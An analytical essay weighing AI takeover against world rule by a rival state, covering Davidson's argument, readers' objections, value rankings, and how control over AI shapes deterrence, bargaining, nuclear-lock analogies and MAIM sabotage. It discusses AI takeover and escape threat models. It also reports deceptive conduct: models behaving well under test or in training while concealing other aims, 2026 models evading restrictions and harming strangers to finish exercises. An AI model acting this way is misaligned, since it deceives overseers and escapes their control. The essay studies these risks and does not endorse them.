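It is uncertain whether anyone could fix a society's course for millions of years. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because of such lock-in, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he called lock-in one of the argument's weakest points. He described his treatment of it as hand-wavy and noted that it rested on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*. *AGI and Lock-In* makes the case more carefully, but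 it is about technical feasibility. A ruler might still not want to fix every detail, or might not get the instructions right the first time.

### Ruling one country or the whole world

A regime could also become permanent without ruling anyone but its own people. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery separates three fears that Americans tend to conflate when discussing the AI race. China might overthrow Western governments, become so rich and admired that other countries copy its system, or merely make its own regime impossible to overthrow. Panickssery thinks the first fear is unfounded because China is not an aggressive nation, and reads some of the best-known warnings as about the third. One of the warnings quoted is from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who worries about repression that would be extremely difficult to reform or overthrow.

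Some also doubt that any country could turn an AI lead into world rule. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues, as Anthropic does, that AI development has no finish line, and adds that competitors will copy any advance, as the Soviet Union did when it ended the American nuclear monopoly after four years. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest, Caplan likewise thought modern communications would prevent the first country from keeping its monopoly for long enough. Neither argument would persuade someone who, like Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could be decisive, because copying takes time.

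If the regime stays within its borders, anyone who gives equal weight to people everywhere should prefer its permanent dictatorship to an AI that rules every country, unless they expect AI to be a fairly good ruler. The regime's citizens would suffer a terrible loss, but they already live under it, so they would mainly lose the chance that its rule will end. Free countries would survive, and their example could still demoralise the regime's human leaders. A misaligned AI powerful enough to take over would have no reason to stop at a border.

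The answer is less clear if several countries become AI-secured dictatorships. Caplan considered the scenario in George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states divide the world. Officials in each would see only misery abroad, with no free country to make them doubt their own system. A world of AI-secured dictatorships, including some countries that are democracies today, could be nearly as stable as a single world government.

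### The argument that human takeover is worse

*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person or small group using AI to take over the world with an AI doing so for itself. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse. He first posted the argument as rough notes and later revised it for Forethought's newsletter.

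Davidson first compares AI with the average person. People fall far short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness was often advantageous during human evolution and still is during people's lives. Developers can choose what they reward when they train an AI, and can watch its behaviour and even its reasoning much more closely than a parent or teacher can watch a child. Davidson finds today's AI systems kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

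There is some evidence that language models can cooperate. A commenter on the original post collected experiments in which models played simple trust games. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, compared with about 37% for people. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate over many rounds, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying each other. The models were old, and as the commenter pointed out, they had no money at stake. In the more recent break-ins of 2026, models harmed strangers to finish an exercise.

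The second step is to assume a takeover has happened and compare only the people and AIs that would seize power, since the average person or AI would not. A person who seizes power is probably less moral than most people, and an AI that does so has come through a training process that failed. Davidson thinks this should lower our expectations of AI more than of people. We know roughly how much people differ from each other, but AI values could be almost anything, so the worst ones may be much further from the average.

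An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the average person's values score 0, and about two-thirds of people fall between −1 and 1. AI systems score 1 on average, but their scores vary three times as much. The 16% of people and the 25% of AI systems with the least restraint would seize power if they could. The values of those who do then depend on how closely restraint goes together with good values:

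| Correlation between restraint and good values | Average score of people who take over | Average score of AI systems that take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.44 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.8 |

If restraint and good values always go together, the AI that takes over is much worse than the human, even though the average AI is better. If they are only loosely related, the AI that takes over is still better than the human.

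Davidson thinks that for AI, seizing power and having bad values are only loosely related. Whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects laws and people's freedom, and much less on what it wants in the long run. Training might fail to make an AI accept correction but still give it fairly good aims. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI was disobedient but only moderate evidence that its values were bad.

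Davidson expects the selection to be harsher for people than for AI. People who would seize the world are likely to score high on the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. If the correlation in the example were 1 for people and 0.3 for AI, the human would score −1.5 and the AI −0.1. But Davidson allows that some dictators are cruel only to stay in power, and might treat people better if they had nothing left to fear.

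Davidson next considers cruelty for its own sake. Some people enjoy hurting others or want revenge. An AI with strange aims might kill people who were in its way, but it would have little reason to torture them, and its developers would try not to train it to. He also thinks competence matters a great deal. A superintelligence that had taken over would be unlikely to blunder into a catastrophic exchange of threats, while a human ruler might. He concedes that a ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. This greatly weakens his point, because anyone who used AI to take over the world would have excellent advice available.

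Davidson's main doubt concerns future training. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may train models mostly on automated tasks that reward success, such as programming. An AI trained this way might care about clear plans, tidy code and finishing on time. If it took over, it could devote much of the future to things of no value to people. He still expects it to pick up some concern for people from the rest of its training.

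That expectation is less safe for a rival state's AI. Davidson has in mind companies that work hard to make their models kind as well as useful. A government that trains a system for war or policing would want it to obey and succeed, and if it stopped obeying, it might have little kindness. His human ruler is also an individual who set out to seize the world, whereas the rival may be a party that already governs a country. A party's leaders are ruthless too, but they did not all rise to power by wanting to rule the world.

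### What might be left of the future under AI

The replies on LessWrong mostly dispute Davidson's view of what an AI would want. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that models trained by trial and error routinely learn goals their trainers did not intend. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong in that case, but the goals of a more complex system might make no sense to people. Davidson had already argued that the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI learn, so an AI would probably want something people could recognise. The evidence for this is mixed, and an AI could still want something recognisable but worthless, such as a world full of rulers.

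Another commenter objected that good behaviour during training is weak evidence of a capable AI's aims. Any system clever enough to take over would understand that it should behave well until it had the chance, whatever its aims were. Training rewards the behaviour, so it would reward a kind system and one waiting to take over alike. If that is right, the first step of Davidson's argument is unsupported, because we don't know that the average AI is better than the average person.

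The weight these objections deserve depends on how hard alignment is. The commenter evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected alignment to become harder as trial-and-error training is used more. When Davidson asked whether the difficulty affected only the chance of a takeover or also how bad one would be, evhub answered that it affected both, because the same failure that makes an AI seize power also makes its values worse.

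Someone else in the thread noticed that the average AI takeover is the wrong one to consider when deciding whether to work on alignment. The work makes a difference only when it turns a near failure into a success, and in those cases the AI would probably have kept some human values without it. The same applies to sharing alignment research, so U in the sharing rule should be the value of the futures in which help would have made the difference. These may be better than the average future in which a rival loses control. But an AI that is almost aligned is not necessarily better than one that is completely alien, because it might care enough about people to keep them alive but misunderstand what is good for them.

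The simplest objection is that a human ruler would keep people alive. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, because most of what people want, apart from physical comfort, involves other people, even if they only want to be feared. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI takeover to lead to extinction by default, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, according to Luisa Rodriguez's introduction to a podcast episode with Kokotajlo.

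A commenter replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed his generals, his party and millions of workers. If he could have replaced anyone with a machine, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity and kept the rest as powerless dependants. A dictator who could design AI companions that were funnier and more loyal than people might not miss human company. This weakens the claim that human rule guarantees survival, but human rule and AI rule would turn out alike only under a dictator like Hitler, and most dictators have not been like him.

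Even a very small surviving population could matter, because things might improve later. Human rulers die, change their minds and can be influenced by people around them, whereas a superintelligence may not. Davidson asked why human rule should be more recoverable, since a ruler would ask AI how to make it permanent. He was told that AI could help a ruler live forever or do without human relationships, but that a human would still be easier to kill or persuade than a superintelligence. Recovery is therefore more likely under a human ruler, but how much more likely depends on AI, which is also what makes permanent rule possible.

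Distance might also limit the damage a dictator does. One commenter suggested that dictators rarely have strong views about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well, and only the places near the dictator would be terrible. But another thought that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would take every galaxy within reach for its energy and leave nobody living there.

### A future led by the Chinese Communist Party

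Davidson compares an abstract human ruler with an abstract AI. The sharing decision also depends on how much worse a future led by the actual rival would be than one led by the state itself, since that difference determines enmity. Oscar Delaney's *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (2025) examines this difference for China and the United States. Delaney, an Australian who works on AI governance, posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are mostly interested in doing as much good as possible.

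Delaney expects the average person's welfare under the party to be fairly high. The party represses people partly because it fears losing power, and with superintelligence it would have little to fear. Tiny drones could stop violent rebels, so the police would have less reason to punish people for what they said. Superintelligence might also make central planning efficient enough to avoid disasters such as the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward. He admits that secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control, so he is far from confident about this. He expects the persecution of minorities to matter little in a future with trillions of people, but only because the party might have assimilated those minorities by then, brutally if necessary.

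He thinks such a future would lack moral progress. Over the past few centuries people have come to take the interests of women, peasants, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and he believes most of these changes began in the West. If there is a moral truth still to discover, a society that tolerates disagreement is more likely to find it than one led by a few officials. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is a liberal democracy, so he blames the system of government rather than Chinese values. The loss could be enormous, because a good civilisation that spread across the universe would fall far short of an excellent one. He concludes that an American lead is better.

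Many readers were less sure:

- Wei Dai, whose family had suffered under the party, was torn and leaned slightly towards preferring a Chinese-led future. Western societies might break up into colonies with vast computing power and their own rules, some of them horrifying.
- titotal thought Delaney treated the party as if it would never change, though its leaders' worldview had changed several times in a century. Delaney answered that superintelligence could be used to prevent further change.
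- Kevin Xia asked whether the United States would remain a democracy after building such AI. Delaney shared the concern but thought a risk of losing democracy was better than not having it.
- Joseph Chu thought a party that still calls itself communist was more likely to share the wealth from AI than American companies were.
- Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that if power is concentrated anyway, the most important thing is how the leaders decide what to do, and whether they would seek to become wiser.

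Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong post, also disagreed about how wealth would be shared. One expected China to distribute the benefits of AI more equally, since American workers' wages had stagnated while the rich grew richer. Another replied that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give households money even in a downturn. The second commenter added that Americans can change their leaders every four years, so they would have a few chances to correct course before anything became permanent, while the Chinese might have none.

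The prospect of permanent rule by a rival regime is the best argument for preferring an American lead, but only if American institutions hold. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems used under different kinds of government and found that the features that help authoritarian rule do not depend on the type of regime. They include merging large databases, relying too much on automated decisions and leaving gaps in oversight, and none of them requires very advanced AI. If an American president or company used obedient AI to stay in power, the country's past elections would be little comfort. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* similarly concludes that an American oligarchy might be preferable to a Chinese one but would still be hell.

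None of these writers compares Chinese rule with rule by a misaligned AI. But even Delaney, who favours an American lead, describes a Chinese-led future in which trillions of people live fairly well. His enmity would then be well below 1 unless he thought a misaligned AI would do almost as much good by accident. It could still be high, however, if the party's rule eliminated most of the value the future could have had.

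### How the ranking depends on what people value

Two people could agree on every prediction above and still rank the outcomes differently.

| What someone cares about most | World rule by a rival regime | Rule by a misaligned AI | Which is preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | Most people probably live | Extinction is likely | The regime |
| Freedom and democracy for their own sake | Little or none, with some chance of recovery | None, with less chance of recovery | The regime, if any life is better than none |
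| Good in the far future | Many lives but little moral progress | Anything from nothing to a great deal | Depends on the AI's aims |
| Avoiding extreme suffering | A small chance of deliberate cruelty on a vast scale | Deliberate cruelty is unlikely | Possibly the AI |

Survival is the clearest reason to prefer a rival regime. Caplan notes that 75% of Cambodia's population was alive after three years of the Khmer Rouge, which killed a larger share of its people than any other totalitarian regime. But he adds that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, and quotes Orwell's vision of a party that seeks power in order to inflict pain. He also describes a milder regime, based on Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, that needs little violence because drugs or genetic engineering make people want what their rulers want. Someone who cares only about how people feel might accept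 such a regime, though it would be among the worst for anyone who values freedom for its own sake.

People who care most about freedom could also decide that both futures are worthless, since nobody would govern themselves in either, and so be nearly indifferent between them. The chance of recovering freedom would still make the regime slightly preferable, and much more so if it ruled only one country, because people elsewhere would still be free.

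In the far future, the comparison depends heavily on whether AI's own interests matter morally. Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, writes that he would see value in satisfying an advanced AI's preferences for their own sake even if he strongly disagreed with its values, and that he has little faith that people are kinder than an unaligned AI would be. On his view, a universe full of AI could contain a lot of value even without people. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes further and argues that people should hand most important decisions to AI that changes its values in response to moral arguments. From this perspective, the main danger is that anyone locks in today's values, whether the ruling party's or anyone else's. But the proposal covers only AI that is aligned, coherent and well tested, and an AI that escaped from a rival's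 laboratory would be none of these.

Human rule looks worst on the question of extreme suffering. One of Wei Dai's worries, in a reply to Delaney, was that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is more common in the West than in China. David Althaus then reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. One question was whether they would create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. About 16–19% of the Chinese respondents consistently agreed with such statements, compared with 10–14% of the Americans, though most Chinese people are not religious.

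Wei Dai doubted the Chinese figures because the filtering there might have missed more careless answers. Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, answered that the measure required several extreme answers in a row, which people clicking at random would rarely give, and that including people who had failed attention checks hardly changed the result. The difference between the countries is too small to decide anything. It matters more that at least one respondent in ten, in both countries, endorsed something worse than extinction for some people. Endorsing this in a survey is not the same as doing it, but a ruler with superintelligence could inflict such suffering on a vast scale, and Davidson expects such rulers to be crueller than average. An AI would be likely to cause suffering on that scale only if its aims involved people in the wrong way, which might happen if alignment half succeeded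 or if someone deliberately gave it cruel aims.

A person who cares above all about preventing extreme suffering could reasonably have an enmity above 1 towards some rivals. That person would have to apply the same reasoning to their own government, since it would also be dangerous if it had power over the world.

### The interests of states and of humanity

Leaders can have much higher enmity toward a rival state than their citizens do. An American president would lose power whether China or an AI ruled the world, but ordinary Americans would lose their right to choose their government under China and quite possibly their lives under an AI.

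Gallup found that more people around the world disapprove than approve of the leadership of both the United States and China, according to *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*. Someone in Nairobi or São Paulo would be living under a foreign power whichever of the two ruled. If the choice were between a rival's controllable AI and an uncontrollable AI that endangered everyone, they would have even less reason than an American to risk the uncontrollable one.

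Humanity's interests also extend further into the future than a government's. A government that plans for the next few decades may see a rival's rule as an ordinary defeat and miss the possibility that it would last forever. Taking the far future seriously makes permanent rule by a rival worse, but it also makes extinction worse, since extinction is certainly permanent. Which of the two is worse therefore depends on how good life under the regime would be.

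Chinese leaders have different reasons from Americans to fear a rival's victory. As Panickssery points out, an American victory could let the United States overthrow the Chinese government, and some American writing on the AI race assumes that it would want to. Chinese leaders might then lose everything, while many Chinese citizens could live much as before, or better. But the leaders decide how much risk of losing control of AI to accept.

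## How control over AI affects deterrence, bargaining and war

Before any regime or AI could rule the world, several armed governments would probably spend a period watching each other's AI and deciding whether to threaten, bargain or fight. During that period, control over its AI would give a government more ways to attack, but also the ability to hold back, which its opponents would need as much as it would.

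### What a government in control can offer

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack would help. It works only on someone who knows about the threat, wants to avoid the response and can stop the attack. The Soviet government met all three conditions. A government that has lost control of its AI does not meet the last one, because the AI may black out a foreign city even if the government is terrified of retaliation.

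Threatening the AI itself would be harder, because its copies might be running in many countries and people might not know what it wants to keep. Rendall and colleagues describe how people and a misaligned AI could end up in a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself alarm the other. People would fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI would expect them to shut it down. Both might then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

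Governments also need control over their AI to keep their promises. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and a government can keep that promise only if its military AI waits for a human decision. A ceasefire requires every drone and hacking system to stop on the agreed day. If some keep attacking, the other side may conclude that the ceasefire was a trick.

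Human forces can also act against their leaders' intentions. On October 27, 1962, while President Kennedy was looking for a way out of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Kennedy remarked that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. That pilot wanted to return home, but a misaligned AI might receive its orders and ignore them.

A government with reliable AI also cannot easily deny responsibility for what the AI does. A rival whose AI often acts without orders can use it to attack a power grid and blame a malfunction. The victim then has to risk either letting a deliberate attack go unanswered or retaliating for an accident.

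An unreliable AI can be useful in a confrontation. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can put pressure on an opponent by raising the risk of a war that neither wants, because a threat to share a risk is easier to believe than a threat to start a suicidal war deliberately. A government could raise that risk by switching on an AI it did not fully trust. But it would have to be able to switch the AI off once the opponent gave in, so the tactic fails with an AI that nobody can stop.

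### How control makes threats usable

The argument for preferring that a rival's AI be uncontrollable is that the rival poses less of a threat if it is afraid to use the AI. *Off Target* made this argument about military AI in general. The argument matters most for nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack.

*Against racing to AGI* describes three ways in which AI could undermine that ability:

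- Swarms of armed drones could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, and could knock out command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves.
- AI could help to locate an enemy's warheads, missiles and submarines, which would make it easier to destroy them all at once.
- AI advisers could leave commanders less time to think, and an enemy could manipulate them.

Better control would make the drones and the search for submarines more dangerous. A general who plans to disarm a nuclear power in a single strike needs every part of the plan to work, and would not entrust it to an AI that sometimes picks its own targets. But better control would reduce the danger from bad advice, unless commanders responded by trusting the AI too much.

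Tan shows how much the temptation to strike first depends on the chance of success. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the victim, D the destruction that the attacker suffers if it does not, and V the value of winning. If the attack itself costs little and waiting is safe, striking first pays only if

V > (1 − π)D/π

Suppose the destruction, D, is 100. If the chance of success, π, is 10%, the prize would have to be worth 900, or nine times the destruction. At 50% it would have to be worth 100, at 90% about 11, and at 99% about 1. Nuclear deterrence works because π is close to zero. Tan thinks a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) offers no such protection, because the loser would be too weak to retaliate.

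Researchers disagree about how far AI could raise π. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that a government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack, such as tiny drones jamming the launchers, might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

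*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that an opponent whose AI kept finding new weaknesses could stay ahead of repairs, because even a modest change to an American warhead typically takes about a decade. It suggests preparing many different ways of striking back instead. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike, even if unjustified, could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

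### The commitment problem

Control also creates a danger before anyone has gained an advantage. If a state expects a rival to become overwhelmingly strong, it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Both sides could be better off with a peaceful bargain, but the rival can't prove that it will keep the bargain once it no longer has to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which Fearon described in a 1995 article on why states go to war.

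Suppose two states are dividing influence over a region, worth 1 in total. In a year, the leader will have an AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage. If they fought today, the laggard would have a 40% chance of winning everything, and the war would destroy 0.1 of value for each side. The laggard can therefore expect 0.3 from fighting and the leader 0.5.

The leader offers to let the laggard keep 0.4 permanently, leaving 0.6 for itself. Both would do better than by fighting if the leader kept its word, but after a year it could take back the 0.4 without risk. The offer is therefore worth 0.4 times the chance that the leader will keep its word, and the laggard does better to fight now unless that chance is above 75%. Even if the leader offered 0.5, the most it could give up before it preferred war, the laggard would need to be at least 60% sure that the leader would keep its word.

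Even a sincere leader may fail to persuade the laggard, who also has to worry about the leader's successors. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, so China would have grounds for doubt. But an American advantage would not necessarily lead to an attack, because a confrontation could use up resources that the United States would rather spend on growth, and any Chinese missiles that survived would put American cities at risk.

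The risk that the leader loses control of its AI gives the laggard another reason to fight. Suppose this risk is 30% and a loss of control would leave the laggard with nothing. Even if the laggard fully trusted the leader's promise of 0.4, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, less than the 0.3 it expects from war. Alignment research would remove this reason for war, but the laggard could still fear that the leader would break its promise.

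Alignment might even help a state make a credible promise not to overthrow a rival's government. Delaney considers whether the United States could write into its AI's specifications that the AI must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a new AI without this rule. He doubts that American leaders would constrain themselves that much. The promise would also require very good control over the AI, so that it reliably followed the rule, and a way for the Chinese government to check that it did.

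States have attacked rivals' weapons programmes before. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also worry that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

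Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what would push leaders towards a preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI summarises their conclusion as being that AI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter adds that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could itself make an attack more likely. Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

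### The locks on nuclear weapons

Governments faced a similar conflict between readiness and restraint with nuclear weapons. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies nuclear command, calls it the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders wanted the weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without proper authorisation. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that many measures that served one aim endangered the other. Leaders also wanted unusually strict civilian control of the weapons, which made the dilemma worse.

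The United States often gave being able to use its nuclear weapons when needed priority over preventing their unauthorised use. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances if there was no time to ask the president. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had the authority to launch. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet bombers massing for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground.

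Orders given in advance may not fit the situation that arises. One American plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, so a Soviet attack might have led the United States to destroy China as well. President Johnson's advisers did not recommend changing the instructions to allow a response against either country alone until October 1968.

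Permissive action links, the locks whose basic designs the United States shared with the Soviet Union, help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. They keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authorities. Without the code, a thief or an officer who has decided to start a war cannot use the weapon. But neither can an officer who has a legitimate reason to fire and cannot reach anyone with the code. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander with authority to launch in an emergency must have everything needed to do so, which a lock would prevent.

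In 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent their unauthorized use. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American officials hoped that the Soviet government would take notice, because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could have started a war that both governments were trying to avoid.

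American officials, by contrast, decided not to share the locks with Pakistan. According to RAND, they feared that greater control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, raising the overall risk.

With China, the main obstacle was that the people who would have had to cooperate had little contact with each other. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries began to work together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Contact between their weapons designers came later, and American accusations of Chinese spying ended most of it in the late 1990s.

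The United States and China jointly opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. NTI helped bring experts from both countries together at the centre in July 2026. These meetings preserve some personal contact, but the participants cannot make commitments for their governments.

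### Where the comparison with locks breaks down

Supporters of sharing alignment research prefer the Soviet precedent, but the Pakistani one may be closer to the case of AI. The Soviet Union already had missiles ready to launch, so a lock was unlikely to make it more willing to use them. American officials thought Pakistan was holding back partly because it lacked control. A rival resembles the Soviet Union if it has already put its AI in charge of weapons, and Pakistan if it holds back its best AI because it doesn't trust it.

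Alignment also differs from a lock in what it does:

| | Lock on a warhead | Alignment of a military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on "never" | Prevents unauthorised use | Makes attacks without orders less likely |
| Effect on "always" | None, or slightly harmful | Makes the AI more likely to carry out orders |
| Effect on power | None | May add to what the owner can use the AI for |
| What it guards against | People | The AI itself, and people who try to hijack it |
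| Whether it works | Engineers can test it | Nobody yet has a reliable method for very capable AI |

The effect on "always", meaning how reliably the AI follows orders, matters most for a state deciding whether to help a rival. A closer equivalent of the lock would be a switch that shuts an AI down unless officials keep renewing their permission, because the switch would not make the AI better at following orders.

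RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". It describes three ways more controllable Chinese AI might harm the United States. China could become a stronger competitor. It could put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into its armed forces, where a malfunction might start a crisis. Or it could rely on AI so widely that a catastrophic accident might spread beyond its borders.

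The last two dangers come from partial control. An alignment method that usually works could persuade generals to give an AI far more authority than it should have, whereas a nuclear lock that usually works prevents most unauthorised launches and doesn't lead anyone to launch more missiles. If an AI made one serious error in every hundred missions and the army used it ten times a year, it would cause about one such error a decade. If better alignment cut the error rate to one in five hundred and the army then used the AI a thousand times a year, it would cause two a year.

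Giving a rival current alignment methods is riskier than giving it a finished solution would be. Engineers can test the lock on a nuclear weapon by entering the wrong code and checking that the weapon stays inert, but a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in a war. A warhead also doesn't try to get around its lock, while several models in 2026 got past restrictions that kept them from their goals.

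The pressures that led Eisenhower to give commanders advance authority will apply to AI too. Feaver and Geers see the same need for speed in cyber defence, where an attack may be over before a president hears of it. They think advance authority was easier to justify for defensive nuclear weapons, which would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, than for weapons that would explode on enemy territory. A government might similarly let an AI defend its own networks without asking, but require a human order before the AI attacked a foreign one. The AI could follow that rule only if it reliably distinguished defence from attack.

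### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could threaten to stop a rival from building AI instead of waiting to see whether the rival can control it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

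Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate the state, and if it loses control, the AI may destroy everyone. A state that took this view would still feel unsafe and keep threatening sabotage even if its rival had solved alignment. Sharing alignment research with the rival would only make the state expect domination instead of a loss of control.

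Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the state in the lead, and gives each a probability:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

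Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI down as the theory predicts. The result is sensitive to the inputs, and would be 51% if each probability were 80%. Delaney also thinks that if the United States slowed down, China would probably agree to limit its own AI, because a government worried enough to attack would have reason to want a mutual slowdown.

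Critics object that states may not know when to attack. Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a missile launch is hard to miss, but AI improves gradually. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM depends on watching a rival's computing power, chips and data centres, which it argues is a bigger problem than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so a state might miss a dangerous project or bomb one that posed no danger.

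Delaney answers that a red line does not have to be exact. Russia does not know precisely which of its aircraft a NATO country would shoot down, and the uncertainty makes it more careful. China could also show where its limits were by starting with small attacks, which would leave time to negotiate.

*Against racing to AGI* raises further objections. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build powerful AI without huge data centres, so sabotage could only delay superintelligence. If developers made their data centres very hard to hack, rivals could sabotage them only with missiles, and a mistake about what was inside one building could start a nuclear war. Deterrence also works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence is dangerous enough for the other to attack over it. And a state that expects sabotage might train its AI to defeat powerful adversaries,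 which could encourage the AI to seek power for itself.

Some measures that would make MAIM safer look strange. Delaney suggests that its supporters should want countries to build data centres far from cities, and should not want the strongest possible protection against hackers. A rival that could easily sabotage a laboratory by hacking would have less reason to use missiles, but weak security could also let the rival or criminals steal the AI.

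Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals' AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that governments can only try to make the situation more stable. If they are right, the choice is between an orderly system of threats and a disorderly one.

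Other papers aim to reduce the reasons to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing to withstand whatever adversaries can do with AI, rather than trying to win or slow the race. A state that can withstand an attack has less to fear from a rival's controllable AI, and so less reason to strike first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study the race and finds that shared dangers, including misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

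### Whether a rival's control would calm its opponents

A state's reaction to learning that its rival had solved alignment would depend on what the rival would have done without the solution. In the earlier example, the laggard gets 0.3 from fighting now. If it waits and the leader's AI turns out not to be decisive, it keeps 0.4. If the AI is decisive and the leader controls it, the laggard keeps 0.4 only if the leader keeps its promise. If the AI escapes, the laggard gets nothing.

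Suppose a cautious leader would leave an uncontrollable AI switched off almost all the time, with a 10% chance that it escapes, and a reckless leader would use it anyway, with a 60% chance that it escapes. If the AI does not escape, it gives neither leader an advantage.

| Leader without alignment | Chance that the leader keeps its promise | Value of waiting without alignment | Value of waiting with alignment | Effect of alignment on the laggard |
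|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0.36 | 0.20 | Alarm: it now prefers to fight |
| Cautious | 90% | 0.36 | 0.36 | None |
| Reckless | 50% | 0.16 | 0.20 | It prefers to fight either way |
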